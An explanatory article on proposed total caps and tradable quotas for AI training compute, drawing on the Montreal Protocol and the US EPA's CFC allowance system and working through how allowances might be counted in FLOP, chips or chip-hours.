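# Compute caps and quota systems for training AI models

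## What a compute cap is, and what a shared total adds to it

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation may go into training AI models. Different proposals would limit a single training run, one company's yearly use, the number of chips factories may make, or the total computation all developers use in a year. A shared total has to be divided among developers, so a larger share for one company leaves less for the rest. Governments have set shared totals for other goods, such as ozone-depleting chemicals, but for AI training they have so far only been proposed.

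### Training compute and its unit

To train a model, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model does well on a large body of data. Training compute is the enormous number of simple arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures how many operations a chip can perform each second.

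*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week (604,800 seconds), that comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure used in European law, would occupy roughly 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 1,000 of them for a year. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips seldom work at their rated speed.

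Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Figures for the newest models are mostly outside estimates. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observe that among the companies with models specialised for reasoning, only the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods and compute use. A regulator who wanted to set a cap would therefore start from figures that developers know but others mostly have to estimate.

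### Why regulate compute rather than data or algorithms

The usual argument for governing AI through compute goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which says that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that few suppliers make it. The paper credits a 2018 work by T. Hwang as one of the earliest to point to compute's importance for governance.

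Compute is detectable because large clusters need a lot of power and space. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and networking, and its building can cover several football fields. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. While one user runs a computation, nobody else can use that capacity, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply is also concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the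 chips that do most AI training.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate data low on detectability and concentration of supply, algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and human talent low on quantifiability. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The researchers qualify the one for compute's detectability, noting that a satellite can find a data centre but that finding it does not reveal which models run inside. A limit on chips could still work without that information, but a limit on training compute is harder to enforce because it depends on knowing what the chips did.

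### Four rules that are easy to confuse

A reporting threshold is a number of operations above which a developer must give the authorities information or take precautions. Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so may pose systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may still train the model, and any number of others like it. Heim and Koessler describe such a threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and Erben and colleagues would have it cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

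A per-run ceiling forbids any single training run above a certain size but doesn't limit the number of runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures. One would prohibit training that uses 10^24 FLOP or more in total, another sets the limit at 10^25, and two set it at 10^27, a thousand times the strictest limit. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

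A compute-share rule sets what fraction of its own compute a company must or may use for a given purpose. The fullest recent example is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In its illustrative version, each company would use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Because the percentages apply to whatever compute a company owns, a company that doubles its stock of chips may also double the compute it uses to make models more capable.

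A total cap, finally, limits the training compute of all covered developers together in a given period.

Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, are planning their training runs for the year ahead. One unit of compute here is 10^26 FLOP. A plans two runs of 3 units each, B plans one run of 3 units, and C plans one run of 1 unit. If their chips did nothing but train all year, they could perform 10, 6 and 4 units of work respectively.

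| Rule | A may train | B may train | C may train | Limit on all three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold of 0.1 | 6, and reports both runs | 3, and reports it | 1, and reports it | None |
| Per-run ceiling of 2 | 6, as three runs of 2 | 3, as runs of 2 and 1 | 1 | None |
| At most half of own compute for training | 5 | 3 | 1 | Half of whatever they own |
| Total cap of 6 | Depends on the division | Depends on the division | Depends on the division | 6 |

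Under every rule except the total cap, a developer can work out its position from the rule, its own plans and its own chips. Under the total cap it cannot. The plans add up to 10 units and the cap allows 6, so 4 units of planned training will not happen, and the cap itself does not settle whose. If A keeps its 6, B and C train nothing. Declining to choose is no way out either, because then whoever trains earliest in the year uses up the total and the cap becomes a race. This is what fixed-sum allocation means: dividing a total cap so that a larger share for one developer is a smaller share for the others. (A cap of 12 would need no division that year, but it would not restrain anybody.)

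AI Futures Project says one advantage of compute-based rules like its own is that they affect all frontier companies equally, so a government could not use them to punish a company it dislikes. A shared total loses this advantage because someone has to set each company's share, or at least choose the formula or market that sets it, and every developer has a reason to lobby over the result.

### The vocabulary of a quota system

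An allowance is the right to use one unit of the capped quantity in a given period, here 10^26 FLOP in one year. A baseline is the past activity from which a regulator calculates a holder's share. Grandfathering means giving out free allowances in proportion to baselines. If A, B and C used compute last year in the same proportions as they plan to this year, grandfathering a cap of 6 gives them 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 allowances. D, a newcomer, gets none because it has no baseline.

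An entrant reserve is the part of the total that the regulator holds back for firms like D. With a reserve of one tenth of the total, D could have 0.6 units and the three incumbents would drop to 3.24, 1.62 and 0.54.

Scarcity rent is the profit a holder earns because the cap makes allowances scarce. Suppose D would pay a billion dollars for one unit that A received for free. Whether A sells the unit or trains with it, A has gained something worth a billion dollars that had no price before the cap.

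The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by summing the squares of market shares in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. For shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, it is 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. Grandfathering keeps the index at 4,600, while the reserve lowers it to 3,826 if D alone receives it. Both figures measure the concentration of allowances, and the market for AI products could be more or less concentrated.

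### Other limits under the same name

The literature also uses "compute cap" in at least two other senses. Sastry and colleagues use it for one of these, a physical limit on networking between chips. Each chip would communicate at full speed with a pre-authorised group of chips and only very slowly with anything outside that group, which would make it hard to assemble the large clusters that frontier training needs. This is closer to a per-run ceiling built into hardware than to a quota, because it does not restrict how many small clusters a company runs or for how long.

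*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses the same idea under the name "fixed set" and doubts that it will remain effective. Newer methods can spread one training run over machines with much weaker links between them (about 100 times weaker in work from Google DeepMind), so a developer could split a large run into pieces that each respect the cluster limit. The paper therefore recommends networking limits only together with mechanisms that track or limit total compute use over time. This gives some support for counting operations instead of restricting networking.

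*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes "FLOP caps", which limit the operations one actor may use in a period, and "hardware caps", which limit the computing capacity it may have. A FLOP cap of this kind covers all of one company's runs together, but not the combined use of all companies. If every developer may use 2 units, however many developers there are, a newcomer raises the total allowed and nothing has to be divided. If the regulator instead sets individual limits by dividing a fixed total, the newcomer's 2 units have to come out of other developers' limits.

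A "compute quota", as Sastry and colleagues use the term, would limit how many AI chips the industry may produce each year. It is a shared total, but of chips, and price would determine how buyers divide them. Sastry and colleagues warn that a quota would probably make compute more expensive, which would most hurt those who can barely afford it now, and that it would discourage investment in chip factories. The quota alone would give the government no control over who gets chips, beyond pricing some buyers out. And because existing chips would keep running, the total compute available for training could still grow under the quota, only more slowly.

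### What a cap is for

Most proposals start from the aim of slowing progress at the frontier. Sastry and colleagues collect the reasons others give for this: developers may be unable to protect dangerous models from theft, safety measures may lag behind capabilities, or society may be unprepared. A total cap may not serve this aim directly. A could use all 3.6 of its grandfathered units on one run, larger than either of the runs it had planned. If the worry is the single most capable model, a total cap would need to be paired with a per-run ceiling, which addresses that worry directly.

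Better algorithms complicate the aim further, because they get more capability out of the same number of operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines how many of a set of past innovations researchers could still have developed under a given limit. It concludes that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress"; the caps that might slow it are 10 to 100 times below what frontier models used in 2025. But the paper tests each innovation separately, against a limit on the size of its training runs. Under a total cap, the experiments would also compete with each other and with the large runs for the same allowances, so the effect could be stronger than the test suggests.

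A related aim is to allow more time for safety work. This aim motivated the 2026 calls to slow down, such as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026). It requires a different design, because some safety research needs a lot of compute, and a cap that counted every operation would restrict that research too. The regulator would have to exempt safety research and therefore distinguish it from capabilities research, which AI Futures Project expects to be very difficult. AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety work, so that a company that did capabilities research under that heading would have to share it with its competitors.

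To save energy, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable "AI Allowances" under an annual cap that covers only inference, the running of finished models for consumers. It rejects a blanket cap on the operations that go into AI development as "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". But someone who wants to save electricity has no special reason to distinguish training from use, and might do better to count kilowatt-hours than operations, since newer chips do more operations per kilowatt-hour.

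The same paper suggests that trading could widen access, since up-and-coming companies could sell their spare allowances for income. But a company that sells allowances has less compute to work with. Access depends less on the size of the total than on how it is divided, and a cap that gave all the allowances to incumbents would make access worse.

### Whether any government has a total cap

No jurisdiction is known to have a total cap on training compute as of December 2026. Several rules use similar numbers for other purposes. China's draft export controls of October 2026 use 10^26 operations as one of three tests for which models need approval before their technology goes abroad, according to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*. The law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*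 (2026) describes a US rule issued in November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence when they know that a data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. This threshold measures computing speed and applies to a data centre or a group of linked ones.

The closest thing to a government quota was the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule of January 2025. Under the terms described in *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* (Crouse, 2025), eighteen allies could buy without limit. In most other countries, buyers without special status could together import the equivalent of up to 50,000 advanced GPUs per country. A government could double its country's limit by signing a security and energy arrangement with the United States. This did not reduce any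 other country's limit, so even this rule did not divide a fixed total among countries. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which "has never been enforced", according to the US government's account in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

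## How production quotas for ozone-depleting chemicals worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland suggested that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which is high in the atmosphere and shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they reach the ozone layer largely intact, where they break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Scientists first reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. On 16 September 1987, governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which limited how much of these chemicals each member country could make and use.

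The Montreal Protocol is the closest working precedent for a shared cap on compute. The treaty gave each country a limit, and each government then had to decide which companies could produce or import the chemicals within that limit.

### How the treaty set a country's limit

A tonne of one CFC destroys more ozone than a tonne of another, so the treaty gives each chemical a weight, its ozone-depleting potential (ODP). The formula is in UNEP's *Article 3*, part of the treaty text that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes. A country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical it produced in a year by that chemical's ODP and adds up the results. The sum is its "calculated level" of production. It weights its imports and exports in the same way, and then:

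consumption = production + imports − exports

Consumption in this sense is whatever stays in the country, even if it sits in a warehouse. The treaty limits production and consumption separately. A country with only a production limit could import as much as it liked, and one with only a consumption limit could make any amount for export.

The original limits, in UNEP's *Article 2*, were percentages of what each country produced and consumed in 1986. One limit covered five CFCs as a group, and another covered three halons, which are used to put out fires. A country could choose any mix of chemicals within a group. Members agreed to freeze CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998.

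They soon went further, agreeing in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. The text now in force, UNEP's *Article 2A*, sets the earlier deadline of 1996. The United States had meanwhile written its own timetable into law. The timetable appears in the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992).

| Year | Treaty as signed in 1987 | US rule of July 1992 | Treaty as later tightened |
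|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 75 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 65 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

(All figures are percentages of the 1986 level for the five original CFCs, leaving aside exemptions.)

Suppose a country made 60,000 tonnes of CFC-11, with a weight of 1.0, and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8, in 1986. Its calculated production was 60,000 + 40,000 = 100,000 weighted tonnes. If it also imported 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and exported 20,000, its consumption was 90,000 weighted tonnes.

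Suppose a country's limits under the 1987 text, from July 1993, are 80,000 weighted tonnes for production and 72,000 for consumption. If it produces the full 80,000 and imports 5,000, it must export at least 13,000 to stay within its consumption limit. Since January 1993, however, a country may no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty when calculating its consumption. If all 13,000 went to such countries, its consumption would be 85,000 and it would be in breach. The country can also change its mix of chemicals. Giving up 10,000 tonnes of CFC-113 frees 8,000 weighted tonnes, enough for 8,000 tonnes of CFC-11.

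The country may exceed its production limit by 10 per cent of its 1986 level (15 per cent from 1998) to supply developing countries or to take over production from another member. It could therefore make 90,000 weighted tonnes instead of 80,000. This would not increase the supply to its own consumers, because the consumption limit stays at 72,000. Under the tightened text, the production and consumption limits fall to 25,000 and 22,500 in 1994, and to zero in 1996.

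This calculation bases each country's limit on its own past levels rather than on a share of a world total, so a country that joins brings its own baseline with it. The treaty came closest to a fixed total in its rule on transfers. A country that had produced less than 25,000 weighted tonnes in 1986 could transfer part of its production limit to another member, or receive part of another's, as long as the two countries' total production stayed within their combined limits.

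A country could also add to its 1986 baseline the output of factories that it was building, or had contracted for, when governments signed the treaty. Its national legislation had to have provided for the factories before 1987, and it had to finish them by the end of 1990. Developers with half-built data centres would have reason to ask for a similar exception under a compute cap.

Members could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of members' total consumption could decide, and the decision bound every member after six months. Adding a new chemical was harder, because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. This difference helps explain how a planned cut of one half became a complete phase-out so quickly. Because the limits could be tightened this way, companies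 could not rely on their future allowances staying as large as the first schedule suggested.

### How the United States divided its limit among companies

Within a country, the limit was a fixed total. In December 1987, EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) required every company that had produced, imported or exported the chemicals in 1986 to report the amounts within thirty days. EPA then gave the companies free allowances in proportion to those amounts, a method known as grandfathering.

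Governments signed the treaty after 1986, the baseline year, had ended, so no company could enlarge its share by producing more. Several would have gained from a later baseline. *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues* (Hembra, 1989), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, cites trade figures showing that US production grew between 1986 and 1987 by 11.0 per cent for CFC-11 and 14.3 per cent for CFC-12. Companies received no allowances for that growth, so even the "freeze" required them to cut production.

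Because the treaty limits both production and consumption, EPA issued two kinds of allowance. A producer needed one of each for every weighted kilogram it made, while an importer needed only a consumption allowance. In EPA's example, a producer with 20 production allowances and 15 consumption allowances can make only 15 kilograms. If it then proves that it exported 5 kilograms to a treaty member, EPA gives it 5 new consumption allowances, so it can use its last 5 production allowances.

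Allowances expired at the end of each control period, so a company could not save them for later. It also needed allowances before it produced anything, and every kilogram it produced beyond them was a separate violation.

EPA's 1992 rule lists the baselines by company and chemical, to the kilogram. (DuPont, the largest producer, even has one of 2 kilograms for methyl chloroform, a solvent.) Added up for the five original CFCs, by unweighted mass, they look like this:

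| Company | Production allowances (million kg) | Share of production | Consumption allowances (million kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 166 | 50% | 149 |
| Allied-Signal | 82 | 25% | 78 |
| Elf Atochem | 53 | 16% | 55 |
| LaRoche | 28 | 9% | 28 |
| Seven importers together | 0 | 0% | 13 |

The production shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,490, which indicates a very concentrated market. The importers held about 4 per cent of the consumption allowances. In each later year, EPA gave all companies the same percentage of their baselines. The total shrank as that percentage fell, but the shares and the index stayed at their 1986 levels.

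Companies could trade allowances from the start, and in 1990 Congress added a condition that every trade must leave total production or consumption lower than it would have been without the trade. EPA met this condition by deducting an extra 1 per cent from the seller's allowances, so a company that sold 100,000 kilograms gave up 101,000. The agency considered the deduction large enough to benefit the environment but too small to discourage useful trades.

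A new company that wanted to make CFCs would have had to buy production allowances from the companies it meant to compete with. Economists at the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, saw tradable allowances as an advantage over fixed limits for each factory, which would have given newcomers no way into the market. But in *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), they also warned that a producer with many allowances might hold on to them to keep prices high. They suggested that EPA keep the right to take allowances from such producers and give them to others.

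### Scarcity rent and the excise tax

EPA gave the allowances away knowing that their holders might make large profits from the scarcity. In its 1988 rule, which Hembra quotes, it acknowledged that the system could bring "substantial windfalls to a small number of CFC and halon producers", and that these windfalls might give the producers a reason to delay substitutes.

EPA had practical reasons for going ahead with quotas. They controlled supply directly and were easy to run because they covered few companies. They were also clearly lawful, while an auction or a fee might not have been. Under US law an agency may charge fees but generally may not levy taxes, and a court might have treated an auction of production rights as a tax. Hembra expected a lawsuit and warned that if EPA replaced its quotas with an auction and lost in court, the country might fail to comply with the treaty. He thought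 Congress should settle the matter.

The competition economists preferred auctions. They said that in the short term a windfall only moves money from the government to companies, without affecting efficiency or competition. But in the longer term, companies that think they can win larger free shares will spend money lobbying for them, and in some circumstances might spend as much as the allowances are worth. An auction would remove most of that incentive and bring the full value of the allowances to the Treasury.

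The size of the rent depended on how far the cap would push up prices, which was uncertain at the time. The Federal Trade Commission economists named three circumstances in which the windfall could shrink or disappear for some firms: plants that cost much more per kilogram when they run below capacity, equipment that owners cannot use for anything else, and customers who stop buying when prices rise. The economists had no information on whether any of these applied.

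At the baseline allowances, each extra dollar on the price of a kilogram was worth about 329 million dollars a year to the four producers, half of it to DuPont. Tightening the cap could have raised the rent even though the producers had less to sell. For example, if output halved and the price rose by 4 dollars a kilogram, the rent would have been about 658 million dollars a year.

In 1989 Congress enacted an excise tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, which let the government take part of the rent. If a kilogram costs 2 dollars to make and the cap has pushed its price up to 5 dollars, the producer earns a rent of 3 dollars. The producer cannot pass on a tax of 2 dollars per kilogram, because at a higher price buyers would want less than the cap allows and some of the producer's allowances would go unused. The price therefore stays at 5 dollars, and the government takes 2 dollars of the rent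 while the producer keeps 1. A tax of more than 3 dollars would push the price above 5 dollars and sales below the cap, so the tax would limit production instead of the quota.

According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), a US advocacy group, the tax raised 360 million dollars in 1990 and over a billion in 1994. Since the permitted quantity of CFCs fell over those years, Congress must have increased the rate or taxed more chemicals. The revenue does not measure the rent, because it includes tax on imports, including goods made with the chemicals, and because buyers may have borne some of the tax. ILSR credits both the tax and the production caps with the rapid phase-out. Because both were in force at the same time, we cannot tell from the US experience how fast the quotas would have worked alone.

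### What the producers stood to gain

The rent gave producers a reason to hold substitutes back, but they were also spending heavily to develop them. DuPont reported spending more than 30 million dollars in 1988 on research and production of alternatives, and it announced commercial production of three of them in Michigan and Texas. Hembra's testimony describes similar plans by DuPont's competitors. The British company ICI was spending about 83 million dollars on the search for substitutes and planned a US plant for about 50 million more. Allied-Signal expected to spend over 250 million dollars on CFC research over ten years and had partnered with Atochem, Europe's largest CFC producer.

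A common explanation is that DuPont came to support limits once it expected to be well placed to sell the replacements. The spending fits this explanation but does not prove it, since a company that merely expected regulation would also have invested. Better evidence that producers' interests had shifted came later, when EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) changed the US timetable in response to petitions and comments from environmental organisations and industry groups that wanted a faster phase-out. However, the excerpted statement of purpose does not single out DuPont, and "industry groups" may include companies that used CFCs as well as those that made them.

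Substitutes still took time to develop, and testing for the toxic effects of lifelong exposure could alone take three to four years. Hembra complained that two of the seven US producers of CFCs and halons had not given EPA the test data it had asked for. Makers of disposable food packaging had already replaced CFC-12 with HCFC-22, which has about 5 per cent of CFC-12's capacity to deplete ozone, but other users had no equally good substitute. No other fire-extinguishing chemical matched halon, and the available alternatives to CFC-blown foam insulated less well.

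### Later dates for developing countries, and exemptions

A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person could delay its obligations by ten years. Its baseline for CFCs was its average for 1995 to 1997. The country had to freeze at that level from July 1999, cut by 50 per cent in 2005 and by 85 per cent in 2007, and stop in 2010. A baseline that depends on future use gives a country a reason to increase its use beforehand, although the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person limited the increase. Richer members also paid into a Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay to give up the chemicals.

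The delay also kept some factories in richer countries open. After 1996, they could still make CFCs for developing countries, up to the average amount they had made for that purpose from 1995 to 1997. According to UNEP, this production then had to fall to 80 per cent in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010. In the United States, a producer that wanted extra allowances for such exports had to give EPA adequate assurances that the buyer would not re-export the CFCs.

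Members could also allow production after 1996 for uses they agreed were essential. US farmers lobbied for a looser test for methyl bromide, a fumigant that members brought under the treaty later, and members agreed to exempt uses where a ban would cause "significant market disruption". This exemption delayed the phase-out of methyl bromide by several years.

A much larger quantity is exempt from the limits because the treaty does not count chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed in 1987 that this "feedstock" use would release insignificant amounts, but it has grown along with the industries that rely on it. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), an essay that argues for stronger controls, puts feedstock use at about 1.5 million tonnes in 2020, more than four times the US production baseline for CFCs. The essay also cites an estimate that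 between 37,000 and 59,000 tonnes of regulated feedstocks escaped into the air in 2019.

### Smuggling and the CFC-11 case

Smugglers exploited the different phase-out dates in the 1990s. From 1996 companies in richer countries could make almost no new CFCs for their home markets, but people there still owned refrigerators and cars that needed them, and factories in developing countries could still make them legally. In the United States, the excise tax made legal supplies even more expensive. Smugglers could also pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which are chemically the same but don't count as production under the treaty. Nobody recorded how much they brought in, so any figure for the trade is an estimate.

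The best-documented breach came after the limit on CFC production had reached zero everywhere by 2010, apart from exemptions. Old foam and equipment still leaked CFC-11, but emissions should have kept falling. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that they had risen instead. According to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol*, emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 67,000 tonnes a year, roughly 13,000 tonnes or 25 per cent more than in 2012. Other scientists used air measurements to locate the source in east Asia, and investigators found illegal production and use by polyurethane foam makers in China. A nationwide enforcement campaign followed, and by 2019 emissions had fallen to about 45,000 tonnes.

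Estimates of the unexpected CFC-11 emissions between 2012 and 2019 range from 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. The US production baseline was about 92,000 tonnes a year. Perhaps another 146,000 to 1,320,000 tonnes went into foam and will escape slowly. These wide ranges show how hard it is to reconstruct hidden production, even with instruments that detect the gas directly.

The treaty's reporting system did not reveal the breach because it relies on what governments declare. Scientists found it because CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, which anyone can sample, but this took them about six years from the start of the rise. These failures are small compared with the treaty's overall result, since members have phased out more than 99 per cent of the production of controlled ozone-depleting substances.

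### How far the comparison with compute holds

The two cases are most alike in how few companies are involved. Four producers held all the US production allowances for CFCs, and few companies train models at the frontier. But EPA limited the companies that made CFCs, not the many businesses that used them. It had considered controls on individual plants, and the Federal Trade Commission economists cite its estimate that these would initially cost industry $227 million, compared with $1.0 million to $1.9 million for tradable permits, auctions or fees. The AI equivalent of the CFC producers would be the chip industry, which Nvidia and TSMC dominate, but a cap on training compute would apply to the chips' users. Regulators would also have to track what those users do with machines that last for years, whereas a CFC producer used an allowance once for each kilogram.

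A packaging maker that switched to HCFC-22 still had its product and did far less harm to the ozone layer, but if an AI developer makes up for missing compute with a better algorithm, it gets the same capability, and the concerns about that capability remain. AI developers also have no obvious replacement product of the kind DuPont hoped to sell. The closest equivalent may be their existing models, which would stay competitive for longer if nobody could train better ones. That could lead incumbents to support a cap, but it would give them no reason to want it tightened to zero.

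CFC allowances were also temporary, so any unfairness in the 1986 shares ended with the phase-out. The CFC quotas provide little evidence about how quotas affect newcomers, because few companies would have wanted to enter an industry that was about to disappear. Quotas for the replacement chemicals, HCFCs and HFCs, are more useful for that. A compute cap might last indefinitely, and grandfathered shares would then keep favouring the companies that were large in the baseline year. A continuing limit is also harder to enforce, because inspectors have to establish how much each company used. Once the CFC limit was zero, new production was illegal unless an exemption covered it.

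The harm from a kilogram of CFC-12 does not depend on who makes it or when. Members may revise the weight assigned to each chemical as science improves, but the chemical stays the same. Trading was therefore safe for the ozone layer, since the damage was no greater if DuPont sold allowances to Allied-Signal. The harm from a unit of training compute can depend on who uses it and when, because algorithms improve and a company could buy up allowances and use them all on one very large run.

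The most serious difference between CFCs and compute is probably military value. A country that gave up CFCs lost a coolant and a solvent, and replacements were already being developed. Governments already treat advanced chips and models as strategic goods, as the US and Chinese export controls of 2026 show, so they would have more to gain from cheating on a compute cap or staying outside it. To deal with outsiders, the Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and, under the 1990 amendments, to stop selling to them. Countries that control the supply of chips could try the same. Few governments would have built their own industry to keep a refrigerant, but one that considers frontier AI essential to its defence might accept the loss of imported chips and build its own chip industry.

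## What an allowance would count

The EPA could count CFCs by the kilogram where companies made or imported them, but what to count, and where, is less obvious for compute. A regulator could count chips as they leave the factory, the hours they run in data centres, or the operations developers use for training. The choice determines who has to report and how a developer could get more training out of the same number of allowances.

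### Converting a cluster into FLOP

William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. Suppose a cluster of exactly 100,000 Nvidia H100s trains for 150 days, or 12.96 million seconds. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, equates about 5,000 H100s with 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which comes to 7.54 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume a utilisation of 40 per cent, meaning that they do 40 per cent of the work they could do at that speed. Then:

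100,000 × 7.54 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 12.96 million s × 0.4 ≈ 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP

With one allowance for each 10^26 FLOP, the run needs 3.9 allowances. It would need 2.9 at a utilisation of 30 per cent and 4.9 at 50 per cent, so an inspector who knew the chips and the dates exactly could still be wrong by a quarter in either direction. (Astra itself probably took more operations, because recent data centres use faster chips than the H100.)

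The same run comes to 360 million chip-hours, whatever the utilisation. A cap in chip-hours would therefore reward efficiency, since a developer that raised utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent would get a quarter more training from the same allowances. It would also reward the use of shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Neither change would save any allowances under a cap in FLOP.

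Chips differ in speed, so chip-hours need weights. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts fleets of different chips into "H100-equivalents", so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. This weight is compute's closest equivalent to ozone-depleting potential, and an engineer can take it from a specification sheet. But a chip may be twice as fast as an H100 with one number format and four times as fast with another, so the regulator would have to choose which format to use.

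### Counting chips at the factory

Counting chips at production would involve the fewest companies. They include TSMC, as well as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which according to *How to Catch a GPU* are the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced chips need. These companies and the chip designers would do the reporting. An allowance would be the right to make one chip capable of training, much as an EPA production allowance was the right to make one weighted kilogram of CFCs.

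In October 2026 a group of 26 researchers proposed setting the number of such chips at zero. Krueger (2026) describes the plan, which he and his co-authors call a "hardwired" pause, in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run existing models. Holliday, another co-author, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict some operations needed for training and could be designed to accept only models that had met safety standards.

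Some inference-only chips would have a single model built in. The company Taalas already makes such chips, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives their speed as about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each user, roughly ten times that of a GPU. Buyers have had little reason to want a chip tied to a model that will soon be out of date, but three of the proposal's authors argue in an article for Mint that a pause on new models would remove this drawback.

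The proposal resembles the end of the CFC phase-out more than the earlier quotas, because it sets the limit at zero and leaves no allowances to divide. Just as the treaty exempted essential uses, the proposal would still let researchers use training-capable chips for declared work in "scientific preserves" under international supervision.

If only production stopped, existing chips would keep running, and the 100,000 in the example could repeat their run more than twice a year for as long as they lasted. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. The hardwired pause therefore also requires a census of existing chips, checks that they are not training new models, and their gradual retirement. This could take a long time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a warning that hardware takes years to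 design and that new AI chips take even longer to replace old ones.

Krueger says the group's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Fithian argues for a high figure because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to save money. Tax records should work well for finding companies' chips, but less well for finding chips that a government is hiding. If the world had 20 million H100s, the missing 0.1 per cent would be 20,000, which would take about two years to do the 150-day run at the same utilisation.

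A limit on production would also slow the growth of compute stocks, which a limit on training alone would not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, during which both countries comply but their compute stocks keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time either country would need to reach the frozen frontier if it began to cheat.

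### Counting chip-hours in data centres

Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, so they would be the natural ones to report them. These companies are often not the developers. Epoch AI notes, for example, that cloud partners own virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, set a partial precedent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts that the order required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models.

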